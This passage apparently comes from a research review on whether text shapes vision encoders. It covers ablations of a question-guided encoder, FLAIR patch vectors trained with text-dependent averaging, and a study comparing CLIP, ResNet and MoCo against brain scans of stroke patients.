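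The text-guided encoder raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 60.49 to 62.02 with a language model of 1 billion parameters, and from 64.25 to 65.54 with one of 3 billion. For the smaller model, the gain was largest on scanned documents (68.61 to 73.92), while the score for reading text in photographs did not change (72.57). Documents contain a lot of small print, and some detail is bound to be lost when the connector merges 1,024 patches into 256 image tokens. An encoder that receives the question can favour the lines relevant to it. Consistent with this explanation, the average gain fell from 1.8 points to 0.9 when the researchers raised the maximum number of tiles per image from two to eight, with 256 image tokens for each tile.

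These gains could come from what the encoder learned in training or from the question it receives at run time. Thirukovalluru and colleagues partly separated these by asking the trained encoder to summarise the details of every image, while the language model still received the real question. The encoder's output for an image was therefore the same whatever the question. The average score was 61.54, which preserved about two thirds of the gain over the ordinary encoder. Giving the encoder the actual question added only 0.48 points. On documents, about half of the gain remained without it.

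The remaining two thirds do not come from training alone. When the researchers also left out the request to summarise and gave the encoder only the opening words "Answer the question about the given image:", the average fell to 60.48, the level of the ordinary encoder. They attribute this drop to the mismatch between this prompt and those used in training. The request to summarise may also put the encoder in a state that suits many questions, which would be a run-time effect of text.

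As a further control, the researchers trained another version with the question replaced by a meaningless string of the same length ("A A A A…"). It scored 60.29, which shows that the extra computation was not responsible.

FLAIR provides a clearer case of a training effect. Xiao and colleagues used its patch vectors to outline objects by comparing each vector directly with the names of possible objects, without the text-dependent averaging. The overlap score on one dataset was 3.1 for a version trained to match captions with a single vector for the whole picture, and 36.9 for a version trained with text-dependent averages. The patch vectors in both versions depended only on the pixels at test time, so text had improved them only through the weights.

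Claims that "language shapes vision" often concern this kind of influence. Chen and colleagues compared three vision models that had the same architecture but different training: CLIP's image encoder learned from captions, a ResNet learned from category labels, and MoCo learned from images alone. In four sets of brain scans, CLIP explained some activity in the visual cortex that the other two did not. They also scanned 33 stroke patients as they looked at pictures of fruit and vegetables. The more intact the connection between a patient's left visual cortex and a nearby language region, the better CLIP matched activity in the left visual cortex (r = 0.41) and the worse MoCo did (r = −0.50).

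None of these vision models received a prompt, so the comparison doesn't test whether a prompt changes what the encoder represents. For the brain, Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. The language region may influence the visual cortex while a person looks at a picture, or the visual cortex may have reorganised in the months after the stroke. Showing the same patients the same pictures after different words would test the first explanation more directly.
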